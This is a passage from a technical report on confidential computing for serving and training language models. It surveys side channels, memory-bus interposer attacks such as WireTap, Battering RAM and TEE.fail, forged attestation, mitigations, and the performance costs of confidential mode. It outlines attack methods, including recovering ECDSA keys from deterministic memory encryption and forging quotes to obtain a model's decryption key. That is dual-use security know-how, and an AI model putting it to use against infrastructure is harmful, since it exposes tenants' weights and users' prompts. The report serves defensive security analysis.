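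*SparSEEty* (2026) extracts tokens by observing a CVM's disk and memory requests. Some serving programs save memory by loading only the weights that each token needs, so these requests depend on the token. The host handles the requests itself, so it can see which disk sectors the CVM requests and when it requests more memory, without needing precise timing. The 16-gigabyte model in the running example would avoid this leak because all its weights stay in GPU memory while it serves requests.

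### Side channels between GPU customers

Researchers have also found side channels in GPU systems, but in the two most recent papers the attacker was another tenant, not the host. The tenants in both papers shared an operating system and were separated by containers or similar software boundaries. Neither setup had the protection of NVIDIA's confidential mode, which runs each tenant's driver inside its own CVM.

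*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read CPU memory directly, and hardware counters record how often it reads each region. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page into the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA lets an operator split a GPU into partitions for different customers, but the partitions share one pool of counters and one driver.

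An attacker in one partition can, without administrator rights, repeatedly read its own memory and note when its pages move. The attacker's page does not move when it should if the victim has used up the counters, and it moves late if the victim is keeping the driver busy.

The researchers first built a covert channel, which lets two cooperating programs exchange messages when the system is supposed to prevent it. The channel based on delays carried 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate. They then spied on victims that did not cooperate. They recognised workloads, including different language models, with about 90% accuracy or higher. They also estimated the number of tokens a model processed, with an average error of 4.6, but did not recover the tokens themselves.

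NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that the attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. Confidential mode would probably rule out this particular attacker, because the modes NVIDIA offers give whole GPUs to one CVM, so no other customer would share the counters or the driver. A tenant that divides its own GPU among several customers would still have to consider the leak.

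Customers with separate GPUs in the same server can still share the memory controller through which the GPUs exchange data with CPU memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a program on one GPU to detect a language model on another GPU in the same server. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages, the attacker's reads slow down, by a median of 80 nanoseconds in one test.

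The length of the slowdown shows how long the model spent generating an answer. The researchers used this to rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, if its refusals were shorter than its normal answers. Two cooperating programs could exchange 20 bits per second.

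The attack works only when the victim sends data to CPU memory continuously, as it does when a model is too large for its GPU and part of its data is kept in CPU memory. A production setup that combined two common serving programs, vLLM and LMCache, transferred data in bursts and did not leak measurably. Even under favourable conditions, the full attack failed on about a third of new victim processes. A provider can nearly eliminate the signal by placing customers on different memory controllers.

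Confidential mode's effect on this channel is hard to predict. Encryption does not hide that data is moving, so some slowdown should remain. But Song and colleagues found that the signal depends on how many different pages the victim touches and is weak when the victim reuses a small area. In confidential mode the driver reuses a bounce buffer, which might weaken the channel by accident. Direct access to CVM memory, which is due to replace bounce buffers, could strengthen it again.

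These channels matter less when the attacker is the infrastructure owner, who can already observe the timing and size of transfers through the bounce buffer without inferring them from another GPU. The owner could also assign itself the neighbouring GPU.

### Copying the weights and watching the work

These attacks vary widely in what they expose. *Staleus*, *Fabricked* and *Mior* let the host read a CVM's memory, which exposes weights as well as prompts. *TDXRay* and *SparSEEty* reveal text but not weights. *PAGE404* and the cross-GPU channel reveal which model is running, how much text it handles and whether it refused a request.

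Leak speeds seem to support the same division. *TELESCOPE* (Rauscher, Weissteiner and Gruss, 2026) used performance counters on a neighbouring processor core to leak memory from an Intel CVM at 52.6 bits per second. A 16-gigabyte model contains 128 billion bits, so copying it at that rate would take about 77 years. At *PAGE404*'s 8,100 bits per second, it would still take six months, and that channel works only if a program with access to the weights cooperates by sending them.

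But the provider usually doesn't need to copy the weights through the leak, because the tenant has already stored them in encrypted form on the provider's disks. It needs only the decryption key, typically 256 bits long, which *TELESCOPE* could transmit in about five seconds if the attacker knew where to find it. *Heracles* and *SKYFALL* recovered keys, so they threaten a model owner more than the small amount of data they extracted suggests. The model owner can reduce the risk by erasing the key from the CVM's memory as soon as the file is decrypted, and by keeping the encrypted file on storage that the provider does not control. The second measure fails if the provider saves a copy of the file as it arrives over the network.

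Without confidential mode, an attacker can take the weights from the GPU side as well. In *CLOAKLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) cite the reconstruction of models from PCIe traffic and an attack that copied GPU memory through a modified driver. Serving programs make copying the memory more useful to an attacker because they store weights in large, regular blocks. Confidential mode protects against both attacks. *CLOAKLM* also scatters the weights around GPU memory to make them harder to steal, but Jain and colleagues do not claim that this would stop an attacker who controls the hypervisor.

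Information about activity can still be sensitive, because a competitor could use it to learn which model a company uses and how busy its service is. Evidence of a refusal is more personal, because it suggests that a particular user asked for something the model treats as forbidden. None of this would let anyone run a copy of the model.

### What remains untested

The evidence is strongest for the CPU and weakest for the GPU in confidential mode. *Staleus* and *Mior* demonstrate access to a CVM's memory but go no further. NVIDIA's design implies that an attacker with this access could take over a GPU session, and doing so should not be difficult, but this is inferred rather than measured. It is also unknown whether an attacker could do it without interrupting a busy service.

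Researchers measured the side channels between GPU customers while running language models without CVMs, so the published accuracy figures do not carry over to a confidential deployment. The bounce buffer changes the pattern of transfers, and encryption adds delays that could either hide the signal or make it clearer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists side-channel leakage from models that generate text token by token as an open problem.

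*TDXRay*, which concerns the tokenizer, is the best evidence so far on language models inside a TEE. Larger services usually process many users' prompts together, which might make individual traces harder to separate, but each prompt still passes through the tokenizer. A model owner would have to run the attack on its own service to learn how much it leaks, and the host-side tools for this now exist.

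## Laboratory attacks with physical access

An infrastructure owner can open its servers as well as control their software. In 2025, two groups of researchers got around Intel's and AMD's memory encryption with an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot. They attacked the CPU's memory, which holds the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and, on Intel servers, the keys that sign attestation evidence.

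### How an observer learns from encrypted memory

Traffic between the CVM and the GPU practically never produces the same ciphertext twice, because the initialization vector changes with every message. Memory encryption on current servers has no such changing number. In simplified form, the processor encrypts a 16-byte block *P* at address *a* with the key *K*:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

The memory encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. *Heracles* also exploited this. Someone watching the memory bus cannot decrypt the traffic but can see which ciphertexts recur. With some knowledge of the program, the observer can work out what data those ciphertexts represent and build a dictionary.

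For example, in ECDSA, a widely used signature method, the signer picks a secret random number *k*, typically 256 bits long, for each signature. Many programs speed up the calculation by preparing a table of 16 values, numbered 0 to 15, and processing *k* four bits at a time. If the next four bits are 1011 (11 in decimal), the program fetches entry 11. Because the program fills the table in a fixed order, the observer can record the 16 ciphertexts and number them. A later fetch that matches number 11 reveals the bits 1011. After recognising 64 fetches, the observer knows all 256 bits of *k*.

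That is enough to calculate the signer's private key *d*. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a public constant, then

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r*  (mod *n*)

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything on the right except *k*, so a single signature is enough.

"Constant-time" code, which hides secrets from anyone watching its timing and memory addresses, does not prevent this. Such code might read all 16 entries and keep only one, but when it stores that entry in its usual working space, the same entry produces the same ciphertext each time. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a post on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, quotes one of the research teams as saying that it could not decrypt arbitrary memory but could still break constant-time cryptography.

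The method works only on data that repeat or that the observer can predict. A 16-byte block holds eight of the model's two-byte weights, and few combinations of eight weights occur twice at the same address, so an observer can't read the 16-gigabyte file off the bus this way. A random key that stays unused in memory is equally safe, because it isn't in the observer's dictionary. A secret is at risk when a program uses it in small pieces, as in the signature example.

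### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The first two attacks targeted SGX, Intel's older trusted execution environment, which protects part of a program (an enclave) instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX matters to GPU tenants because Intel uses SGX enclaves to sign the quotes of TDX machines.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap in September 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, they built a passive interposer, which only observes, from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. They used it to recover the key that signs SGX attestations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying the key came from a machine "in fully trusted status", so a verifier had no reason to reject it.

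*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes. It also describes how the researchers used the key to forge an attestation and join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential. The network then sent them the secret seed that its members share.

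Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer, which interferes with the signals. It maps two memory addresses to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as harmless. The same team had achieved a similar effect in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. According to Shen and Qin, the new interposer evades the startup check for duplicate addresses. Intel (2025) says the attack let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. Because the attacker can also change data, Battering RAM is more powerful than a dictionary attack. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

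Both attacks worked only on DDR4 memory. The confidential H100 machines at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud use newer processors with DDR5, so at first these attacks mainly threatened providers who pair an H100 with an older processor such as AMD's Milan.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* the first attack that physically intercepts memory traffic on DDR5 servers. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work. Their device captures only a small part of the server's memory traffic, so they used control of the host's operating system to make the data they wanted pass through that part. The attack therefore requires both physical access and control of the host, which the infrastructure owner already has and an outsider would struggle to get.

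| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Observes | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, and an attack on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Observes | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key, and signing keys from a CVM on AMD Zen 5 |

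The results of TEE.fail differ between Intel and AMD. On Intel, Chuang and colleagues extracted a provisioning certification key. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign quotes. Anyone who holds it can certify their own signing key and forge quotes for machines that don't exist. The processor had Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", so the usual advice to require the latest updates does not help. According to *Physical integrity*, the researchers filled one forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate".

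On AMD's Zen 5, TEE.fail recovered signing keys that OpenSSL was using inside a CVM. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it restricts only the hypervisor, not a device on the memory bus. The attack did not recover AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where a physical attacker can reach them, whereas AMD's security processor handles AMD's. TEE.fail therefore exposes a tenant's secrets on AMD but does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD attestation evidence, which would require something like the software attack on Milan.

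*TEE.fail* (2025) lists Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. These include the processors with TDX that providers commonly pair with confidential GPUs. Azure's Genoa machines also use DDR5 and deterministic encryption, so the attack probably works on them too.

### From a stolen key to the model's weights

A dishonest owner could use TEE.fail in two ways. The first is to obtain the model's decryption key with forged evidence, as with a stolen Milan seed. The owner can use the provisioning key from any one of its Intel servers to forge a CPU quote for an ordinary virtual machine. The GPU report must still be authentic, but it can come from a GPU in another computer.

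Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a tool from the company Phala Network for running containers in TDX machines. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They then ran two applications without any protection, a host for programming notebooks and a front end to a language model, and the NVIDIA check still passed.

NVIDIA's signature was genuine, but only the approved software in a confidential VM links the GPU's evidence to the CPU's, and this attack ran without a confidential VM. Binding the evidence to the encrypted connection doesn't help either, because the owner can write whatever value the verifier expects into the forged quote.

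A forged environment also lets the owner alter the weights, log every prompt or substitute another model while the tenant keeps receiving valid attestations.

The second way is to extract a secret from a genuine environment while it runs, leaving its attestation intact. Chuang and colleagues recovered the private key of an SGX enclave on Secret Network from its memory traffic, then used it to get the network's master key. A GPU tenant may depend on a similar key. If the key service encrypts the model's key with a public key whose private key is held in the CVM, an owner who recovered that private key could also decrypt the model's key. Fitting a device under a memory module normally requires switching the server off, so the owner would have to install it before the tenant's machine starts, which is easy for a company that prepares its own servers.

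None of the three attacks took a key from a GPU or read its memory, which on an H100 has no slot for an interposer. They also didn't recover the session keys that protect traffic between the CVM and the GPU. These keys are random, so a dictionary doesn't reveal them directly, but an attacker who could read memory at will, as in Battering RAM's attack on SGX, could copy them. According to *Physical integrity*, TEE.fail's demonstrations on blockchain systems ran on a test network and a non-production service. They prove that the technique works, but give little evidence of how hard it would be to use unnoticed in a busy data center.

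### Whose promise covers the memory

Intel and AMD both responded that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. For that reason, AMD plans no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to its notices *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel writes that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It stated these limits in 2021 and does not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

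AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a way to run unauthorised code on the security processor, an attack that also requires physical access. In December 2025, AMD released new firmware for several processor generations as an additional layer of defence. AMD fixed this attack but not those on the encryption engine, probably because only this one could be fixed in firmware. Firmware can correct a fault in the security processor's software, but the encryption engine is part of the silicon. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no microcode update can change it.

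These statements undermine NVIDIA's stated goal that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". For DDR memory, Nertney and Mandakolathur rely on the CPU vendors, who say that such attacks are out of scope. The current version of their white paper dates from August 2025, before any of the three attacks became public. A tenant should rely on this protection only for the link to the GPU, not for the server's main memory.

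In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier objects to Intel and AMD's exclusion of these physical attacks, arguing that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The chip makers did document the exclusion, and encrypted memory still defeats simpler attacks, such as reading the memory modules after power-off. But companies buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider, which has physical possession of the machines. Schneier therefore seems right about what customers expect.

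### Changing the encryption

A new encryption engine would be the most complete defence, because it would work no matter who owned the building. It would have to produce different ciphertext on every write, even when the data had not changed, and use a tag to reveal altered data. The processor would also have to detect when someone put back an old block together with its old, valid tag. The security company Fortanix has reported a potential attack of this kind to Intel.

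Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that came close to this, varying its encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this variation on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Varying the encryption requires the processor to store an extra number for each piece of memory. In a simple design with an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, the counters would take up an eighth of that terabyte, and the processor would have to fetch them constantly. Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because of performance, and considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

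Intel says that an optional integrity mode, available from the fifth generation of Xeon onward, adds protection against attacks that create duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. The mode adds a tag to the data in memory but does not make the ciphertext vary, so it is unlikely to stop a dictionary attack.

Software can vary the data instead. According to a press report quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, the researchers suggest that a program attach a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of sensitive data before storing them. The processor then encrypts a different block each time, so the ciphertext no longer repeats. This doubles the memory the data occupy, which would be too much for 16 gigabytes of weights but acceptable for the few kilobytes used to handle a key.

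A model owner could build this into its image today, and it would work against a dishonest owner of the machine as well as an outsider. But the programmer has to find every place where the software processes a secret, including in third-party libraries. It also can't protect the Intel enclave that holds the provisioning key, because the model owner doesn't control that enclave. Intel could harden the enclave, which would make quotes harder to forge, but the attack on Secret Network shows that secrets elsewhere in memory would remain exposed.

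### Proving who holds the chip

Most other proposals leave the hardware as it is and try to establish that a trusted party holds the chip. An ordinary quote identifies the processor but not its holder, and *Physical integrity* gives an example from Google Cloud. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential machines, and anyone can run it on an Intel server at home. The resulting attestation looks the same as one from a Google data center, because Google does not sign a statement that the processor belongs to it. *Physical integrity* reports that Google was working on a way to link the processor to the company. Azure already provides such a link through a virtual security chip whose certificate leads back to Microsoft.

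The simplest remedy is for the model owner to keep a list of the identifiers of the processors it rents and reject all others. This works even against forged quotes, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen provisioning key to the chip it came from. An attacker who extracts a key from a second-hand server can only impersonate that server, which is not on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists or some proof of location, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing them.

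Someone still has to vouch for the list, and the proposals differ mainly in who does this.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP | Part of AMD's firmware interface |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Included in Intel's attestation software |
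| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and, in emulation, Arm | Open-source prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a security chip | Intel TDX | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent members | Intel and AMD | Early operation |

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simple endorsement scheme. When an organisation installs a server, it reads the chip's identifier from evidence signed by Intel or AMD and issues its own certificate for that identifier. A verifier performs the normal attestation and also checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. The organisation can revoke the certificate when it sells the server or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

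Data Center Execution Assurance, the scheme proposed by Rezabek and colleagues, takes longer because it uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's signature. This delay matters little to a model owner, because loading the weights after the key release takes much longer. More importantly, the TPM is another component that could have flaws, but it can also provide evidence about the provider's host software, which a certificate for the chip alone cannot.

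"Proof of Cloud" is both the title of the paper by Rezabek and colleagues and the name of an alliance of companies that keeps a registry of processors and their locations. zkVerify (2025), one of the members, says that several members check and sign each entry and that no group can change the registry alone. According to *Physical integrity*, however, only the first of three planned levels was in operation. At that level, people visit to confirm that a provider controls a given machine. The registry did not yet have a public lookup interface, and visiting every processor would be hard in a large cloud.

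All of these schemes help against outsiders but do much less against the owner of the data center. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center's operator as a disinterested third party. If that operator fits an interposer to a listed server, the server still has the correct identifier, a valid certificate and a true location. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a post about the same design, describes the design as combining two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data center operator, so a dishonest operator would compromise one of them.

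The Alliance's outside witnesses are a partial exception, since they don't rely on the operator's word about who holds the machine. But they can confirm only what they can see on the day of their visit. The operator could add the interposer afterwards, or extract the provisioning key beforehand and keep it.

### Guards, cameras and a dishonest owner

The usual reply is that one dishonest employee at a large cloud provider can't easily do what a lone researcher can do in a laboratory. *Physical integrity* lists the armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. It calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment, bring it past the guards, install it in a working server and retrieve the data. Each step creates records or witnesses. Providers can make the attack harder by separating duties, so that the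 technician who can open a server has no control over its software. This is particularly effective against TEE.fail, which requires both physical access and control of the software.

Rezabek and colleagues also argue that a provider caught tampering with its customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, similarly says in a passage quoted in *Physical integrity* that a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. Glaze thinks the technology's purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customer data, and that removing the host from the trust boundary entirely is the wrong goal.

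These arguments are persuasive about rogue technicians and routine spying on many customers, but weaker where one successful operation is enough. If a key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a dishonest provider needs only one provisioning key to forge attestations. It could take the key from a single server in a private laboratory, where its own guards would protect the operation. The forging is then done entirely in software and needs very few people. Schneier gives three minutes for TEE.fail and *Physical integrity* gives about 15, and either would fit into an ordinary repair. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM and says that the attack leaves no trace.

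Approved lists and guards therefore work better together. A list forces the attacker to tamper with a server the tenant rents, and guards and cameras make it harder to do so unnoticed. The combination still depends on the provider's internal controls, but more people would have to take part in the attack or ignore it. Separate firms can add a further check. For example, if the provider leases space in another company's building, the landlord's staff can record when someone opens a cabinet or removes a server.

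A government could pressure a provider without involving many staff. *Physical integrity* cites the more than 11,000 national security letters issued in 2023, which are US demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The paper probably overstates what these letters can achieve. They cover certain customer records but not the contents of customers' data, so an order to tamper with a server would need a different legal basis. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because a secret order would reduce the risk to the provider's reputation and might forbid its staff to speak.

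The risk of a physical attack also depends on the provider's size. A company with a few dozen GPU servers may have one engineer who repairs the hardware and administers the hosts, and it may have less reputation to lose. Attestation looks the same whether the server belongs to such a company or to a large cloud provider, so a tenant with valuable weights would need to ask about access logs, repairs and staff roles, and preferably have an outside auditor check the answers.

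Using several providers makes tampering easier to detect but increases the risk that the model's weights are stolen, as *Physical integrity* explains. If a tenant runs the same computation with two providers and the results differ, one of them may have tampered with it. But each provider that receives the decryption key could steal the weights, so a model owner whose main concern is secrecy is safer with fewer providers.

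## What protection costs in speed and scale

Confidential mode slows some workloads, so a tenant needs more GPUs to do the same work. A 3% drop in throughput means renting about three extra GPUs for every hundred, and a 28% drop means renting nearly 40. Published results for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation cover more than this range, and most of the variation comes from software.

The detailed Blackwell benchmarks come from Phala, Confidential AI and NVIDIA, which all have a commercial interest in confidential computing. They describe their settings in enough detail to compare the results, some of which are unflattering.

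### Fast computation and slow transfers

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a borrowed server with eight B300 GPUs and Intel TDX. Yin and Wang both work at Phala, the company behind dstack. A large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that stayed entirely on the GPU took 7,038 milliseconds instead of 7,029. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that access controls, not encryption, protect the GPU's memory, so the GPU has nothing to decrypt while it computes. In a separate test, memory speed fell by almost 9%, which Yin and Wang do not explain.

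Transfers between the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the GPU slowed far more, from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. At those rates, transferring the 16-gigabyte model in the running example would take 1.4 seconds instead of 0.3, which a tenant would hardly notice at startup. The slowdown matters more during serving, because the program makes many small transfers for every token it generates.

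Programs normally hide the delay from these transfers by running several at once, in parallel queues called streams, and by computing while they wait. Confidential mode removes most of this overlap. When Yin and Wang issued 32-byte copies from 16 streams, each copy took about 40 microseconds, the same as with a single stream. In normal mode, the extra streams cut the time from 17 to 13 microseconds. In confidential mode, copies that should run in the background also blocked the CPU thread that requested them until they finished.

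The bottleneck is the GPU's limited set of encrypted copy channels. All the streams in one context (the working state that a program sets up on the GPU) have to share them. Opening more contexts raised the transfer rate to 60–70% of normal, but adding streams did not. Faster encryption would help little. Turning off only the widest version of the processor's AES instructions lowered the combined rate in both directions by just 3.4%, though turning off all of them cut it from 40.4 to 5.5 gigabytes per second.

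Each transfer also has a fixed setup time, which Yin and Wang estimate at about 330 microseconds. Sending 32 bytes at 11.3 gigabytes per second would take about 0.003 microseconds, so setup accounts for practically all the time a small copy takes. The 330-microsecond estimate is uncertain because they inferred it from timings inside the virtual machine, and their own test with tiny copies gave a much lower figure.

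### Where a 26% loss came from

The effect on serving depends on how often a workload moves data between the CVM and the GPU.

| Workload on B300 | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B with 1.19 requests per second | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | −14.2% |
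| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −24.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −27.6% |
| Restoring saved context, time to first token | 405 ms | 935 ms | +131% |

The GPT-OSS service lost little speed because requests arrived slowly and the link was mostly idle. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, and choosing that part adds small transfers at every step. In the last test, the serving program had moved its stored results for earlier text to CPU memory and had to copy 1.1 gigabytes back to the GPU for each request.

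Yin and Wang then examined Qwen3.6-27B more closely, with 128 requests running at once in vLLM. They measured only the steady state, where the loss was larger than in the table: throughput fell from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second, or 26%. Almost all the lost time came from one kind of operation, which reserves fresh memory and copies a short list of numbers to the GPU. It took 0.032 milliseconds in normal mode and 1.389 in confidential mode, an extra 1.357 milliseconds. The recording contained 1,138 of these copies:

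1,138 × 1.357 ms ≈ 1.54 s

The total slowdown in the recording was 1.56 seconds. vLLM makes six such copies each time it generates the next token for every request. These add about 8.1 milliseconds, so they also account for most of the slowdown in a single step, where the measured time per token rose by 8.7 milliseconds.

This shows where the delay occurs but doesn't fully explain it, since each copy lost about four times the estimated setup time. Yin and Wang tried combining some of the copies and reusing memory instead of allocating it again, but neither saved more than one millisecond per token. Changing the order of the transfers helped much more, so most of the 1.357 milliseconds was probably spent queuing behind other transfers.

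### Fixes in software

By default, vLLM fetches the results of one step while it prepares the next. In normal mode this saves about three milliseconds per step. In confidential mode the transfers queue up anyway, and trying to overlap them adds about four milliseconds. In a further test, switching the feature off with one command-line option raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The same server reached 4,522 in normal mode with the feature on, so the option recovered 57% of the loss. It also cut the delay in restoring saved context from 935 to 413 milliseconds, close to normal.

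Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that keeps the overlap but has a separate CPU thread wait for each copy. With 512 requests running at once, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. The patch therefore recovered about half the loss and brought throughput to 92% of normal, although their abstract describes this as recovering up to 92% of the loss.

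The largest gain was in loading GPT-OSS-120B, a file of 59 gibibytes (63 gigabytes), which took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method and 8.4 seconds with a loader that sends parts of the file through eight contexts in parallel. The contexts take about nine seconds to create and remove, so the loader creates them before the transfer and removes them afterwards. Both times were measured in confidential mode, and the paper gives no normal time for comparison, so they do not support its claim that confidential mode causes a 34-fold slowdown. At the measured transfer rate, a single context could have moved the file in under six seconds, so slow loading software accounts for most of the 287 seconds. The faster loader is still useful to a tenant who has to restart a service or switch models.

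Most of the B300 results come from single runs, because Yin and Wang had to return the server. They advise readers to rely on the large effects rather than small differences. The command-line option worked on three kinds of workload. They could not repeat the test of the 30-line patch on the B300, though a version for the older H200 improved throughput by 6–7%.

### Why no single overhead figure holds

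*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential AI, reports performance losses from under 1% to 39% on one server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine, disks and GPUs.

| Model and setup | GPUs | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified serving software | 1 | 34–39% |
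| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, ten prompt and answer lengths | 1 | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, prompts of 32,768 tokens | 8 | Too small to measure |

The single-GPU results differ mainly because of the same lost overlap that Yin and Wang found. Asad and Grunseid used another serving program, SGLang, and also moved the waiting to a separate thread. They identified a further delay of about 12 microseconds for each command that starts a small program on the GPU, because confidential mode encrypts these commands. When vLLM served a nine-billion-weight model, it issued about 185 commands per step, which added more than two milliseconds. A CUDA graph avoids most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and submitting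 it as one. In an artificial test that recorded the whole step this way, confidential mode took 1.04 times as long as normal, compared with 2.41 times without a graph.

When a model runs on several GPUs, the slowdown also depends on how the tenant divides the model among them. Tensor parallelism, a common method, splits every layer across the GPUs, which must then combine their partial results at each layer. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of the NVLink connections between GPUs by 11–18% and raised the delay of a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. MiniMax-M2.7 lost less throughput to encryption on four GPUs than on eight because fewer GPUs had to exchange results, and the four-GPU setup still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Short answers slow down proportionally more because these exchanges are largest while the model reads the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay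 over more tokens.

Newer hardware can increase the relative loss. The workload that lost 26% on a B300 lost about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000, according to Yin and Wang. The B300 finishes its computation sooner, while transfer delays stay about the same.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with confidential computing turned on. Its own table for a large Qwen model on B300s lists throughput losses from 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9% over 14 settings, so 98% is close to the best case and 96% would describe the results better. NVIDIA ran this test with patches to SGLang and to a library of GPU programs, so a tenant who installs the standard versions may lose much more speed.

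An academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), measured similar losses of 4–8% on the H100, from the previous GPU generation. The losses shrank as prompts grew longer and more requests ran together. When Llama 2 ran on a single Intel processor without a GPU, protection reduced throughput by less than 10%. For some workloads, using Intel processors alone was cheaper than renting a confidential H100, so a tenant with a small model may not need a GPU.

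A tenant can therefore serve most models this way at an acceptable speed, provided someone tunes the software. Tuning is harder than usual because confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling. It also makes the GPU's event timers unreliable, so programs that use them to pick the fastest method may pick a slower one. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. Other overheads are minor. Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's roughly 183 gigabytes of memory and does not increase power consumption.

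### Training on one server

Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs exchange results throughout each step, and software cannot remove the delay from encrypting that traffic. Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion weights on eight B200s. Each step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, 13% longer than the 13.95 seconds in normal mode. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer in confidential mode. At these rates, a 30-day training run would take three or four days longer.

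The speed penalty rose to 24% when the 41-billion-weight model was trained with 8-bit numbers, which speed up the computation but not the exchanges between GPUs. The paper recommends the 16-bit format for confidential training. An organisation adapting an existing model to medical or financial records could probably accept a speed penalty of 11–13%, if the job fits on one server.

### Groups of GPUs and the switches between them

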